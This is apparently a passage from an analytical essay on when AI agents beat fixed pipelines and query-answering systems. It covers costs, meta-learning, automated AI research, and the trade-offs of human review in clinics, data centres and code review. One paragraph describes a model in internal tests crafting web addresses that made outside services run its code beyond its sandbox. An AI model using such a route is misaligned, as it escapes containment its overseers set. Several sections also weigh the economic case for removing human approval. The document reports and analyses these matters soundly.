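A programmer can set the sequence of steps in advance instead of letting an agent choose each one. In 2024, a program called Agentless repaired software bugs this way. It had a language model find the code most likely to be at fault and write several possible repairs, then ran tests to choose one. It fixed more bugs on a standard benchmark than the open-source agents of the time, and it cost little to run.

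A fixed sequence can even decide which model to try first. Suppose a reliable checker recognises a right answer. One model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while another costs $5 and succeeds 90% of the time. If the second one tried is used only when the first fails, the average cost is

cheap model first: 1 + 0.5 × 5 = $3.50

expensive model first: 5 + 0.1 × 1 = $5.10.

Either order succeeds 95% of the time if the two models fail independently. Wang (2026), in *Computing with Agentic Oracles*, proves that the cheapest order always starts with the model with the lowest cost divided by its chance of success. A few lines of ordinary code can apply that rule.

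Wang also shows that if you know exactly how an agent uses a model, you can write an ordinary program that queries the same model, behaves the same way and uses no more tokens. The proof leaves out the labour of writing and maintaining that program. Wang suggests that saving this labour is a separate practical advantage of agents, and it may often be worth more than the tokens.

Since 2024, developers have moved on to tests for which planning a fixed sequence of steps would take enormous labour. Anthropic describes one, FrontierSWE v2, that includes translating a large scientific program from one programming language into another. The strongest models often work on a task for close to 20 hours, and a programmer would find it very hard to foresee every step. Anthropic's and OpenAI's tables compare agents with other agents on such tests, so they don't show how much a well-designed fixed sequence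 could achieve. Models have also had more practice using tools during reinforcement learning, which probably favours agents.

More freedom and more thinking can still make a result worse. On FrontierCode, a test of changes to existing software, Fable 5.1 scored highest at medium effort, with 63.6%, and did worse at every higher setting. With more effort, its repairs were correct more often, but it also made more small changes that nobody had requested, which the test counts as failures. A fixed sequence of steps could block edits to other files. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton University project that publishes costs alongside scores, reported in 2025 that greater reasoning effort had reduced accuracy in most of its runs.

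### Whether answers are getting cheaper

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, a 60-fold drop, or about 74% a year. The paper adds that prices have fallen even faster after adjusting for quality, because a model that cost $0.10 per million tokens in 2025 did better on most tests than GPT-4 had at $30.

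In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) finds a much slower decline. Zhu matched 21,024 posted prices from January 2025 to July 2026 with a scale of ability based on 4,605 test scores. The price of a given model fell by only about 7% a year. Quality-adjusted prices fell by about 40% a year (95% interval roughly 10% to 59%), entirely because better models were released.

The two studies cover different periods, and a median can also fall because companies start to sell more small, cheap models. Zhu's estimate is fragile too. It depends on a few tests that tie the ability scale together, and models may have seen the questions from six of them in training. Leaving those six out barely changes the ranking of models, but under two of Zhu's methods it reduces the estimated yearly fall by 0.40 to 0.51 on a logarithmic scale, where the main estimate is only 0.51.

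Neither set of figures for token prices tells a buyer what an answer costs, because newer models often write many more tokens. If the price of a token falls by 40% while the number of tokens per answer rises by two thirds, the answer costs the same as before:

0.60 × 1.67 ≈ 1.

Zhu concludes that the data don't establish any decline in the quality-adjusted cost of a completed task.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) accounts for longer answers by multiplying the tokens a model used on a test by their price. It uses the cheapest seller found for each model, so it measures the lowest price available for a given level of performance. Zhu's index, which uses posted prices more generally, can fall more slowly even when a careful shopper is getting rapidly better value. The two approaches differ partly in whose costs they measure, and a firm that must use a particular supplier will learn little from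 the cheapest price on the market.

Recent coding tests suggest that some tasks are getting cheaper. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, measured scores and costs on jobs based on real use of its product. At maximum effort, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 73.4%, compared with 70.5% for Fable 5, and cost a little over half as much per task. At medium effort, Fable 5.1 scored 68.0% for $3.53 per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort scored 67.2% for $5.69. If the score is treated as the share of tasks completed, each completed task cost $5.19 with Fable 5.1 and $8.47 with Sol. But the test covers one kind of work, and the comparison appears in the system card of the company whose model did better, so it doesn't contradict Zhu's more cautious conclusion about the market as a whole.

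### How much of the gain needs access to the world

Wang treats a system's control over its own reasoning and its access to an environment as separate capabilities, and counts a system as agentic if it has either. A system that has only control over its own reasoning is still a query-answering system by the definitions used here.

Wang proves that such a system can save tokens with no access to the world at all. Suppose a problem takes 20 stages, and each stage produces 1,000 tokens that every later stage needs. A system that remembers its work reads 20,000 tokens. If it forgets everything between stages, somebody has to send it the whole record each time:

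1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 210,000 tokens.

If reusing remembered text costs a tenth of the normal price, the system with a memory would cost as much as 39,000 tokens at full price, and its advantage would fall from a factor of 10.5 to about 5.4. Wang's proof concerns an artificial problem in which every earlier token matters, and in practice a good summary would often be enough. Still, OpenAI found the same kind of waste in the official ARC-AGI-3 harness.

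Power to change the environment adds a risk that more computation can't always remove. A wrong answer usually costs only another query, but a wrong action can put the goal out of reach for good. If each action has a 1% chance of doing so, a job of 100 actions can succeed at most

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

of the time, however many tokens the system spends. A person who approved the risky steps could raise that limit, and so could software that made them reversible.

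Most of the gains measured so far in answering questions don't require the ability to make lasting changes outside the system. Longer reasoning, voting and memory need no outside access. The gains on Humanity's Last Exam came from reading web pages and running code in a *sandbox*, a closed-off part of a computer where programs can't affect anything else. ARC-AGI-3 does require moves, but a person could make each move the system named, though the game would be very slow. The main exception is a question that nobody can answer without a new experiment.

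But read-only access is harder to guarantee than it sounds. In internal tests, Anthropic gave a model a tool that could fetch any web address the model wrote. Anthropic found that a model could write addresses that made public web services run its code outside the sandbox and send any request. It replaced the tool with one that opens only addresses already in the conversation, such as those in search results. Fable 5.1 scored its 65.0% with the restricted version.

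## Whether learning how to learn requires an agent

Tools and extra computation can improve a model's answers without changing how it learns. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern expects agents to improve how they learn as well, by meta-learning and eventually by designing themselves. Machines can now do some of both, but most successes so far have come from programs that people started and judged, and a query-answering system could use many of the results.

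### Two loops

Meta-learning has an inner loop, which learns one task, and an outer loop, which improves the inner loop over many tasks. The standard example is the *two-armed bandit*, a pair of slot machines that each pay 1 with a fixed but unknown probability. You have 100 pulls to divide between them. The inner loop is your method of finding the better machine while winning as much as you can. The outer loop adjusts that method according to your winnings over thousands of new pairs.

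Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a small network with a memory in this way. Before each pull, the network received its last choice, the reward that followed and the pull number. An ordinary RL method adjusted the network's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, over 20,000 pairs of machines. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on new pairs. It could still learn which machine was better because its memory carried results from one pull to the next. The best training runs beat two standard hand-designed methods but not the Gittins index, a calculation that is optimal for such problems. Without the rewards as input, the network did no better than chance.

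A learned method can use patterns that a general one ignores. Suppose the two machines' chances of winning always add up to 1, and you start with no idea what they are. A win on the left machine raises its estimated chance from 1/2 to 2/3 and lowers the right machine's to 1/3. A method that treats the machines as unrelated leaves the right one at 1/2 and wastes pulls on testing it. Networks trained on linked pairs learned to use the link, but then did worse on unrelated pairs.

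The network also learned to pay for information. In another test it had five pulls on eleven machines. One of the first ten paid 5 and the other nine paid 1, while the eleventh paid at most 1 but its payout revealed which machine paid 5. A player who tries the first ten machines in turn until one pays 5 earns 11 on average. Starting with the eleventh earns

0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55.

The trained network used the eleventh machine first, even though its expected payout was 0.55, compared with 1.4 for a random choice among the others.

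Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, published a very similar method in the same month. It rewards the network for its total over several attempts at the same task, and the network keeps its memory between attempts. Nobody has to program the exploration, as the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, because finding out about a task early raises the later rewards. These are some of the average winnings:

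| Problem | Random choice | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 machines, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 50 machines, 100 pulls | 49.8 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 50 machines, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

On the hardest problem, RL² achieved only about 88% of the Gittins index's improvement over random choice. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network by supervised learning on recordings of the index's choices, and it matched the index. The network was therefore capable of the better strategy, but RL had failed to find it. Supervised learning worked because it could copy a good method that somebody had already invented.

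### Learning from a prompt

The outer loop can also be ordinary prediction. Wang and colleagues describe a 2001 method by Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues that trained a network on a series of related tasks and gave it the right answer to each example one step later. After training, the network could improve at a new task without any change to its weights.

Language models do this on a far larger scale, and researchers call it *in-context learning*. OpenAI's GPT-3 was trained only to predict text. Brown, Mann and colleagues reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that it added three-digit numbers correctly 34% of the time with no examples in its prompt and 80% of the time with worked examples. The examples also show the model what kind of answer to give, so part of the gain may have come from recognizing the task. But recognition can't fully explain such abilities, because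 Lampinen and colleagues' small network, which learned by copying, worked out causal links that differed from any in its training.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain how prediction can produce a learner. Imagine training a network on the tosses of many coins, each with its own bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After h heads in n tosses of a new coin, the best estimate of the chance of heads is

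(h + 1) / (n + 2).

If a network is trained on tosses of many coins, each with a chance of heads drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, its best prediction for heads on a new coin is 50% before the first toss and 80% after seven heads in eight. A network that always predicted 50% would have an average log loss of 0.69 per toss, while one that counted heads and tails would approach 0.50 on long sequences. Training to reduce the loss therefore favours networks that count, even though nobody programs them to learn about new coins. The network keeps the count in its memory, so its weights can stay fixed.

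Ordinary text contains similar problems. If a document lists English words with their French translations, a model can predict the next entry better once it has inferred that the list gives translations. Pretraining is the outer loop, and reading the prompt is the inner one. Neither requires the model to act on anything, which is strong evidence that a system can learn how to learn without being an agent. However, the model retains what it learns from a prompt only temporarily, because its weights don't change.

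### When a predictor acts on its own predictions

A model that predicts an expert's actions well can still make mistakes when it acts on those predictions. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Shaking the foundations* with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that one. A model trained on records of the expert learns that opening a box always reveals the prize.

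Now let the model choose without knowing where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice as though the expert had made it, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1:

P(prize in box 1 | the expert opened box 1) = 1

P(prize in box 1 | *do*(open box 1)) = ½

As in the mouse experiment, *do* means setting something deliberately. The model should use the second formula but uses the first, a mistake the researchers call a *self-delusion*.

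Opening the box would soon correct this mistake, but uncertain results can let it persist. Suppose two illnesses are equally common. Doctors who have a blood test always prescribe drug A for the first and drug B for the second. The right drug cures 80% of patients and the wrong one cures 30%. A model without the test prescribes A, and the patient doesn't recover. If the model counts its own prescription as evidence, it stays certain of the first illness and prescribes A again. If it learns only from the result, the probability of the first illness falls to

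0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 22%,

and it should switch to B.

A system can make this mistake without having power over the outside world. Ortega and colleagues begin with an imaginary restaurant chatbot that keeps telling a customer that cheeseburgers are on the menu, even after the customer corrects it. A chat model could do the same if it treats its own earlier sentences as evidence.

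The problem disappears if the model has all the information the expert had, such as the blood test. If the model can't have that information, developers can train it on what the expert would have done in its place, so that it learns to treat its own actions as choices. This training is still supervised, but like DAgger, it requires the model to make its own attempts.

The same difficulty affects LawZero's plan to build an agent on top of its Predictor. In the doctors' records, 80% of patients who took drug A recovered. But if a scaffold prescribed A without a blood test, only 55% of patients would recover (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3). To get the right forecast, the scaffold would have to query the Predictor for the recovery rate when A is prescribed by someone who doesn't know the test result.

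### Programs that design networks

Gwern expects networks designed by RL agents to perform better than those designed by hand. He imagines a service in which customers upload examples and a measure of error, and a network designs the best network for their task. He also quotes François Chollet, who created the Keras software library. In January 2019, Chollet suspected that in less than ten years, all the tricks published since 2015 for designing and training deep networks would be "entirely superseded by automated search techniques."

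In *architecture search*, a program proposes a network design, trains it and uses its score to choose the next one. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, found that nobody could exactly reproduce any of the recent methods they surveyed from leading conferences. All but two of the papers reported only the best design found, apparently from a single run. This makes luck hard to rule out, because even if ten designs are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best score will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average.

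Li and Talwalkar also compared architecture search with choosing designs at random. On two standard tests, random choice did at least as well as ENAS, a leading method of the time. People had already limited the search to promising kinds of design, so even a random choice was likely to be good. The result is evidence against the idea that a system gains much by choosing its own design, though it concerns the search methods of 2019.

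Chollet's forecast, which runs to January 2029, is unlikely to come true in full. People designed the Transformer in 2017, and it is still in general use. More recent searches also keep many hand-designed parts. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), for example, searches for new learning rules but fixes the network's design, the optimizer and the training loop in advance.

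### Learning rules found by machine

An RL system needs a rule for changing its weights after each batch of experience, and people used to write these rules by hand. As late as 2022, *Discovered Policy Optimisation* observed that searches with little built-in structure had not yet beaten handwritten rules. In its own approach, a machine learned part of a rule, and the researchers studied the result and then wrote a new rule as an explicit formula.

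*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes DiscoRL, which learned a whole reinforcement-learning rule. In the inner loop, many agents learned to play games, while a separate network set targets for their behaviour and predictions. The outer loop adjusted that network so that the agents learned to score higher. According to *Paper Notes* (2026), a summary of the research, the version trained on 57 Atari games, Disco57, scored 13.86 on those games, averaged over the middle half of the results. This was higher than the score of any earlier rule. Disco57 also worked on other sets of games it had not trained on. A second version, Disco103, trained on a wider variety of environments and did better still.

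*GREMLIN* (2026), a paper about a smaller system of the same kind, estimates that the search used about 600 million steps of experience per game, or 34.2 billion in all. A person making 15 decisions a second would need about 72 years to play that much. *GREMLIN*'s own search took 224.8 million steps, about 150 times fewer, partly because its agents received a few numbers about each situation instead of images. The amount of experience a search needs matters less if many people can use the rule it finds, and Google DeepMind has released Disco103 for anyone to use.

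A rule that works well in one setting may not suit another, just as the networks trained on linked slot machines did badly on unrelated ones. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) points out that DiscoRL's successes came from games with a single learner. When two systems learn to cooperate, each changes the problem the other is trying to solve. Goldie, Wang and colleagues note in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) that researchers have rarely compared different ways of searching for rules, so it is also unclear which is best.

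DiscoRL used agents, and its result supports Gwern's view that machines can improve on hand-made ways of learning. But like AlphaGo Zero, those agents acted only inside games, and researchers set up the search program and tested its results. Oh and colleagues conclude that automated methods may lead the design of RL algorithms in future.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches through ordinary computer programs. Language models propose changes to a program, another program scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method known before. It also sped up code used in training Google's Gemini models by 23%, but this reduced the total training time by only 1%. That code must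 have accounted for only about 5% of the training time, which is the most that any speedup of it could have saved.

Anyone can check the matrix result, but the figures for training savings come from Google. Researchers have since used AlphaEvolve to look for learning algorithms for multiplayer games with hidden information. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* reports that some of the new algorithms beat the best existing ones.

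AlphaEvolve depends on people to choose a problem and write the program that scores the answers. It can then run for a long time without supervision, but it needs only a computer to test code on, and people can inspect the winning program before they use it. Small improvements that a program can score may also add up. Genewein and colleagues estimate that AI algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, and they attribute most of that gain to many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs.

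### AI systems that do AI research

Much AI research has no program to score it, because someone has to decide which questions are worth asking and whether the results answer them. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision. The figure is self-reported, and it also relies on Claude's assessment of its own work, because Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading.

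An Anthropic system card from the same month found no sustained twofold acceleration in the company's research. The two figures are compatible. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would speed up by a factor of only

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35.

This assumes that a share of the work takes the same share of the time. Claude would then have to take over at least half the work to double the speed, unless it also helped people do their part faster.

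Faster research matters because it can build on itself. Genewein and colleagues describe a cycle in which AI speeds up research and the research produces better AI, so the rate of growth rises. They expect practical limits to slow the cycle eventually, though nobody can yet predict when, and they think the automation of AI research "has only just begun". As in Drexler's proposal, the cycle doesn't need a system that improves itself, because engineers could build each new system with training methods that a query-answering system suggested.

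The best independent test of whether agents could do the work alone is small. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and companies have released stronger models since July. But it took researchers who already knew the subject to reject these results, whereas AlphaEvolve's scoring program can reject a bad idea during the search.

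## What a human in the loop costs and what it prevents

A person has to spend time judging an AI system's work before they can reject it. Gwern's economic case for agents depends heavily on the time this takes. The case for keeping a person in the loop depends on how many mistakes they would stop and how much damage each mistake would do.

### How much time approval takes

Let h be the share of a process's total time that a person's approval takes. If the machine's part becomes s times as fast, the total time falls from 1 to h + (1 − h) / s, so the whole process speeds up by a factor of

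1 / (h + (1 − h) / s).

If human approval takes a fraction h of the original time, the whole process can't become more than 1/h times faster, however fast the machine becomes. This limit is called *Amdahl's law*. For example, if approval takes half the time, improving the machine can at most double the speed. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern applies this to high-frequency trading, where a firm whose overseer causes half the delay will always trade later than a fast rival with no overseer.

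Removing a step that takes 10% of the time leaves 90% of it, so output rises by a factor of 1 / 0.9, or about 11%. (Gwern's figure of 10% is the time saved.) The gain from removing the person grows as the machine gets faster, even if the person works as quickly as ever:

| Machine's time per case | Person's time per case | Person's share | Output after removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 10 minutes | 10% | 1.11 times as much |
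| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 50% | 2 times as much |
| 1 minute | 10 minutes | 91% | 11 times as much |

The law describes how long one case takes. A bank that wants to process more loans, and doesn't mind how long each one takes, can pay more reviewers to work in parallel. This doesn't help a trading firm, because each trade still has to wait for its own approval. Hiring also has limits. Gwern notes that the US Air Force has struggled to find and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones.

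### When review pays

A simple rule sets the benefit of review against its cost:

value of a review = error rate × loss per error × share of errors caught.

If a system makes mistakes in 2% of cases, each mistake costs $10,000 and a reviewer catches 70% of mistakes, each review saves an average of $140. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, the saving falls to $35. A firm that pays $50 per review, including the cost of delay, therefore benefits from keeping the reviewer only if the error rate is above about 0.7%.

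Reviewers may also get worse as systems get better. Someone who checks 50 cases a day will meet one error a day at a 2% error rate, but only one every four days at 0.5%. Gwern compares such overseers to drivers who follow satellite navigation without thinking. If the share of errors caught falls to 30%, the value of a review falls with it:

| System's error rate | Reviewer catches 70% | Reviewer catches 30% |
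|---|---|---|
| 2% | $140 | $60 |
| 0.5% | $35 | $15 |

The rule also overstates the value of review because it ignores the correct decisions that reviewers overturn. If a reviewer wrongly changes 0.5% of correct decisions, and each of those changes costs $10,000, the average loss is about $50 per case. At a 0.5% error rate, even the better reviewer then loses $15 more per case than they save, not counting the cost of the review itself.

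Human review can be worth paying for even when errors are rare, if each error is expensive enough. If a system is wrong in 0.5% of cases and each error costs $1 million, a review that catches 70% of errors is worth $3,500 per case. We should therefore expect people to stop reviewing routine decisions long before dangerous ones, at least where whoever decides whether to keep the review also bears the loss. For the rarest accidents, though, this calculation relies on an error rate that is mostly a guess.

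A firm can also review only the cases where the system is least confident. If the least confident 10% of cases contain half of the errors, and the overall error rate is 0.5%, then the error rate among those cases is 2.5%. Each review there is worth $175, and the other 90% of cases don't have to wait for a reviewer.

### When a person makes the answer worse

In *advanced chess*, each player is a person who may consult a computer. By Gwern's account, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, players left most of the game to the programs, but still helped considerably by choosing between the moves that several programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, decided more and more games. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game.

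Chess is close to the worst case for a human reviewer because the program has all the relevant information and the goal never changes. A loan officer, by contrast, may know something about an applicant that isn't in the file. Gwern also points out that human error now causes most airline accidents, and doubts that pilots who oversee an autopilot make flying safer. The accident count is weaker evidence because it leaves out the accidents that pilots prevented.

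*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared them using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is how Karnofsky wanted people to use tools.

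The result depended on which of the two was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54. One research team tested both situations with the same experimental design:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
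| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

For every 100 hotel reviews, people changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. With the birds, they corrected 17 more answers per 100 than they made wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, though they didn't test this directly.

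Newer models haven't changed the pattern. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same three researchers used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which had been in the earlier review. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have made errors that nobody noticed.

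Combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled a different part of the task. The researchers call this finding exploratory, and only three experiments in the 2024 review had assigned separate parts in advance. The finding makes sense, though, because a person who redoes the AI's whole job is most likely to make its answers worse where the AI is better than the person.

These experiments measure average performance, which suits hotel reviews but not a job where one mistake could outweigh thousands of successes. A reviewer who slightly lowers a system's average accuracy could still be worth having if the remaining errors are less serious. Where the law requires a person to decide, the useful comparison is between that person working with AI and working alone, and AI usually helps.

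### An eye clinic that let the machine decide

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) reports a direct test of what happens when a machine's answer no longer needs approval. The trial took place at an eye hospital in Bangladesh with far more patients than its three retina specialists could see. A program examined photographs of the eyes of 993 people with diabetes and reported whether they had eye disease that needed a specialist.

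The program examined every participant in the same way. On 54 randomly chosen days, all participants then saw a specialist, whatever the result. On the other 51 days, those the program classified as free of disease could go home. The clinic completed 1.14 visits by patients with diabetes per specialist-hour on the first set of days and 1.59 on the second, an increase of 40%.

The specialists saw about 1.12 patients with diabetes an hour on both kinds of day, so the whole gain came from the 331 people who never reached them. The patients they did see were also sicker on average. The program gave many healthy people a quick answer, but the number of treatments scheduled per day didn't rise (0.61 with the program deciding and 0.70 without). The trial was too small to rule out a modest increase.

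Judged against human graders' readings, the program detected 93.9% of disease and correctly cleared 84.0% of healthy patients. These rates and the number of patients it referred imply that it missed disease in five or six of the 331 people it sent home. The trial limited the danger by asking the people sent home to return for a general eye examination in three months instead of the usual twelve. A mistake that somebody will probably catch in three months does much less harm than one that nobody will catch, so it is easier to do without immediate review.

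The trial covered one disease in one clinic, and the company that makes the program employs some of the researchers. The evidence is still unusually clear, because random assignment separated the effect of removing approval from the effect of having the program. The trial also shows that a system doesn't need to be an agent in Gwern's sense to bring this gain, since the program only classifies photographs and the hospital decided to act on its answers.

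*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* observes that autonomous eye screening increases access and throughput but loses the continual feedback that clinicians would provide. A clinic that stops checking the patients the system clears no longer learns how often the system misses disease, which it needs to know to decide whether checking is worthwhile. It could re-examine a random sample, but rare errors take many examinations to measure. The clinic would need to re-examine about 480 cleared patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that the share with missed disease had doubled from 2% to 4%.

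According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer of this program, the first autonomous diagnostic AI that US regulators approved, accepts liability for the program's errors by contract in place of the clinician. This arrangement is exceptional. It gives a clinic less reason to pay for review, but it doesn't reduce the harm those errors do to patients.

### Cooling a data centre

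Google moved from using AI to recommend cooling settings in its data centres to letting AI control the cooling directly. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings, which operators checked and applied by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned some useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the load over more equipment. But they also said that applying the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could save as much energy without the manual work.

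The 2018 version takes readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If an operator needed ten minutes to check and apply each set of settings, one day's recommendations would take 48 hours of work. A single operator could apply only some of them, or apply them late.

The system uses neural networks to forecast how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, then chooses the combination that should use the least energy within the safety limits. Tallinn described this kind of arrangement in 2011.

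Google's engineers replaced the operator's approval with eight safety mechanisms. The software discards any action with a low confidence estimate and checks the rest against limits that the operators have set. The local control system then checks the instructions again before carrying them out. If the AI breaks a limit, the system automatically switches to a neutral state, and the operators can take over at any time. The engineers also restricted the range of settings the system could use, giving up some energy savings for reliability.

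Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12% when autonomous control began to about 30% nine months later. They compare the energy used per unit of cooling with its level before AI control. They attribute the rise to more data, as the number of training examples grew from about 12 million to more than 80 million. Both figures for efficiency come from the period of autonomous control, so they don't show how much Google gained by removing the operators' approval. Gamble and Gao give no figure on the same measure for the recommendation system, so the best evidence for direct control in this case is the labour it saved.

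The operators now set limits and watch for trouble instead of approving each change. This works well for cooling because engineers can write down most of what could go wrong, such as a temperature that is too high, and a program can check for it instantly. Such limits would be much harder to write for a system that negotiated contracts.

### YouTube's recommender

Gwern also cites YouTube, which went from predicting the next video a viewer would watch to using REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, explain the motive for such changes. Most recommenders estimated only a viewer's immediate response, although a recommendation also affects what the viewer does later. Suppose one video would hold a viewer for 10 minutes, after which the viewer leaves. Another would hold the viewer for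 6 minutes and lead to 8 more. If later minutes count for 90% as much as immediate ones, the second video is worth

6 + 0.9 × 8 = 13.2,

and the system should recommend it.

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) described a recommender that chose among millions of videos and learned from records of what earlier versions had shown. Such records can mislead a learner, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates with a simulation of ten items worth 1 to 10 points. If the old system showed the 10-point item once in every 55 recommendations and the 5-point item six times, the 10-point item earned 10 points in total and the 5-point item earned 30. Correcting for how often the old system showed each item lets the learner find the best one.

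*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that the gains were below 1% of watch time in live tests, and that each test changed one component rather than the whole recommender. *Learned Ranking Function* (2024) describes a later YouTube method that still uses predictions of viewers' short-term behaviour, combining them to improve long-term satisfaction.

A gain of a fraction of a percent may be worth a lot to a company of YouTube's size, but YouTube got it by changing the system's training objective, not by removing a human from the loop. The system's power to act stayed the same. Viewers chose what to watch under every version, and even before the change nobody approved each recommendation.

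### Code that waits for a reviewer

Programmers usually submit their work as a *pull request*, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before it becomes part of the program. Because of AI, writing a pull request is now much faster than inspecting one.

In June 2025, a software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double accepted pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers until April 2026. By then the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. Total pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review.

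The company coped mainly by handing review to machines:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

About half of all pull requests got a human approval with no comment, before and after. Many of these approvals may have involved little checking, so requiring a person to approve every change doesn't guarantee that anyone has studied it.

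He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed. This suggests that the reviews the company gave up had prevented few serious errors, or that automated review caught those errors instead. But reversals are a poor measure of faults that take months to appear. The increase in output is also uncertain. When He and colleagues compared developers with their co-workers in the same months, they attributed a rise of about 46% to AI, and they consider this company an unusually favourable case.

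Evidence from public software projects also shows people reviewing less. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub received no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing that took place. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across projects from 224 organisations, a second person reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, but fewer than 30% of those from people who ran fleets of agents. Agents can explain only part of that gap, because only about 50% of the same people's pull requests were reviewed in early 2024, before such tools were in use.

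AI-written code may also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code took people 11.8% more rounds to review than human-written code. He et al. found no extra rounds at their company, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance.

### Where the bottleneck moves

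Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the extra code reaches users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. For developers who used every kind of tool, including agents that work alone, the gains shrank at each stage towards a finished product:

| Measure of output | Level after adopting AI tools, compared with before |
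|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. It would be 0 if neither could replace the other at all. For a single stage that gives the two equal weight,

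output = (½ × X⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where X is the work arriving from the previous stage and H is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling X raises output by 21%, while an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%. Amdahl's law is the same formula with −1 in place of each −3 and of the −1/3. It corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5 and would let output double. The estimate therefore implies that human effort limits software production even more tightly than the simple calculation suggests.

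An agent that could also review and release its own work would relax these limits. The next constraint would probably be demand, since people would have no more time to use the extra applications. In four large application marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new applications, but no increase in the total use of new applications during their first three months. The extra applications may be of poor quality, or people may be slow to discover them, and the data don't show which.

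## What buyers pay for and what autonomy costs when it fails

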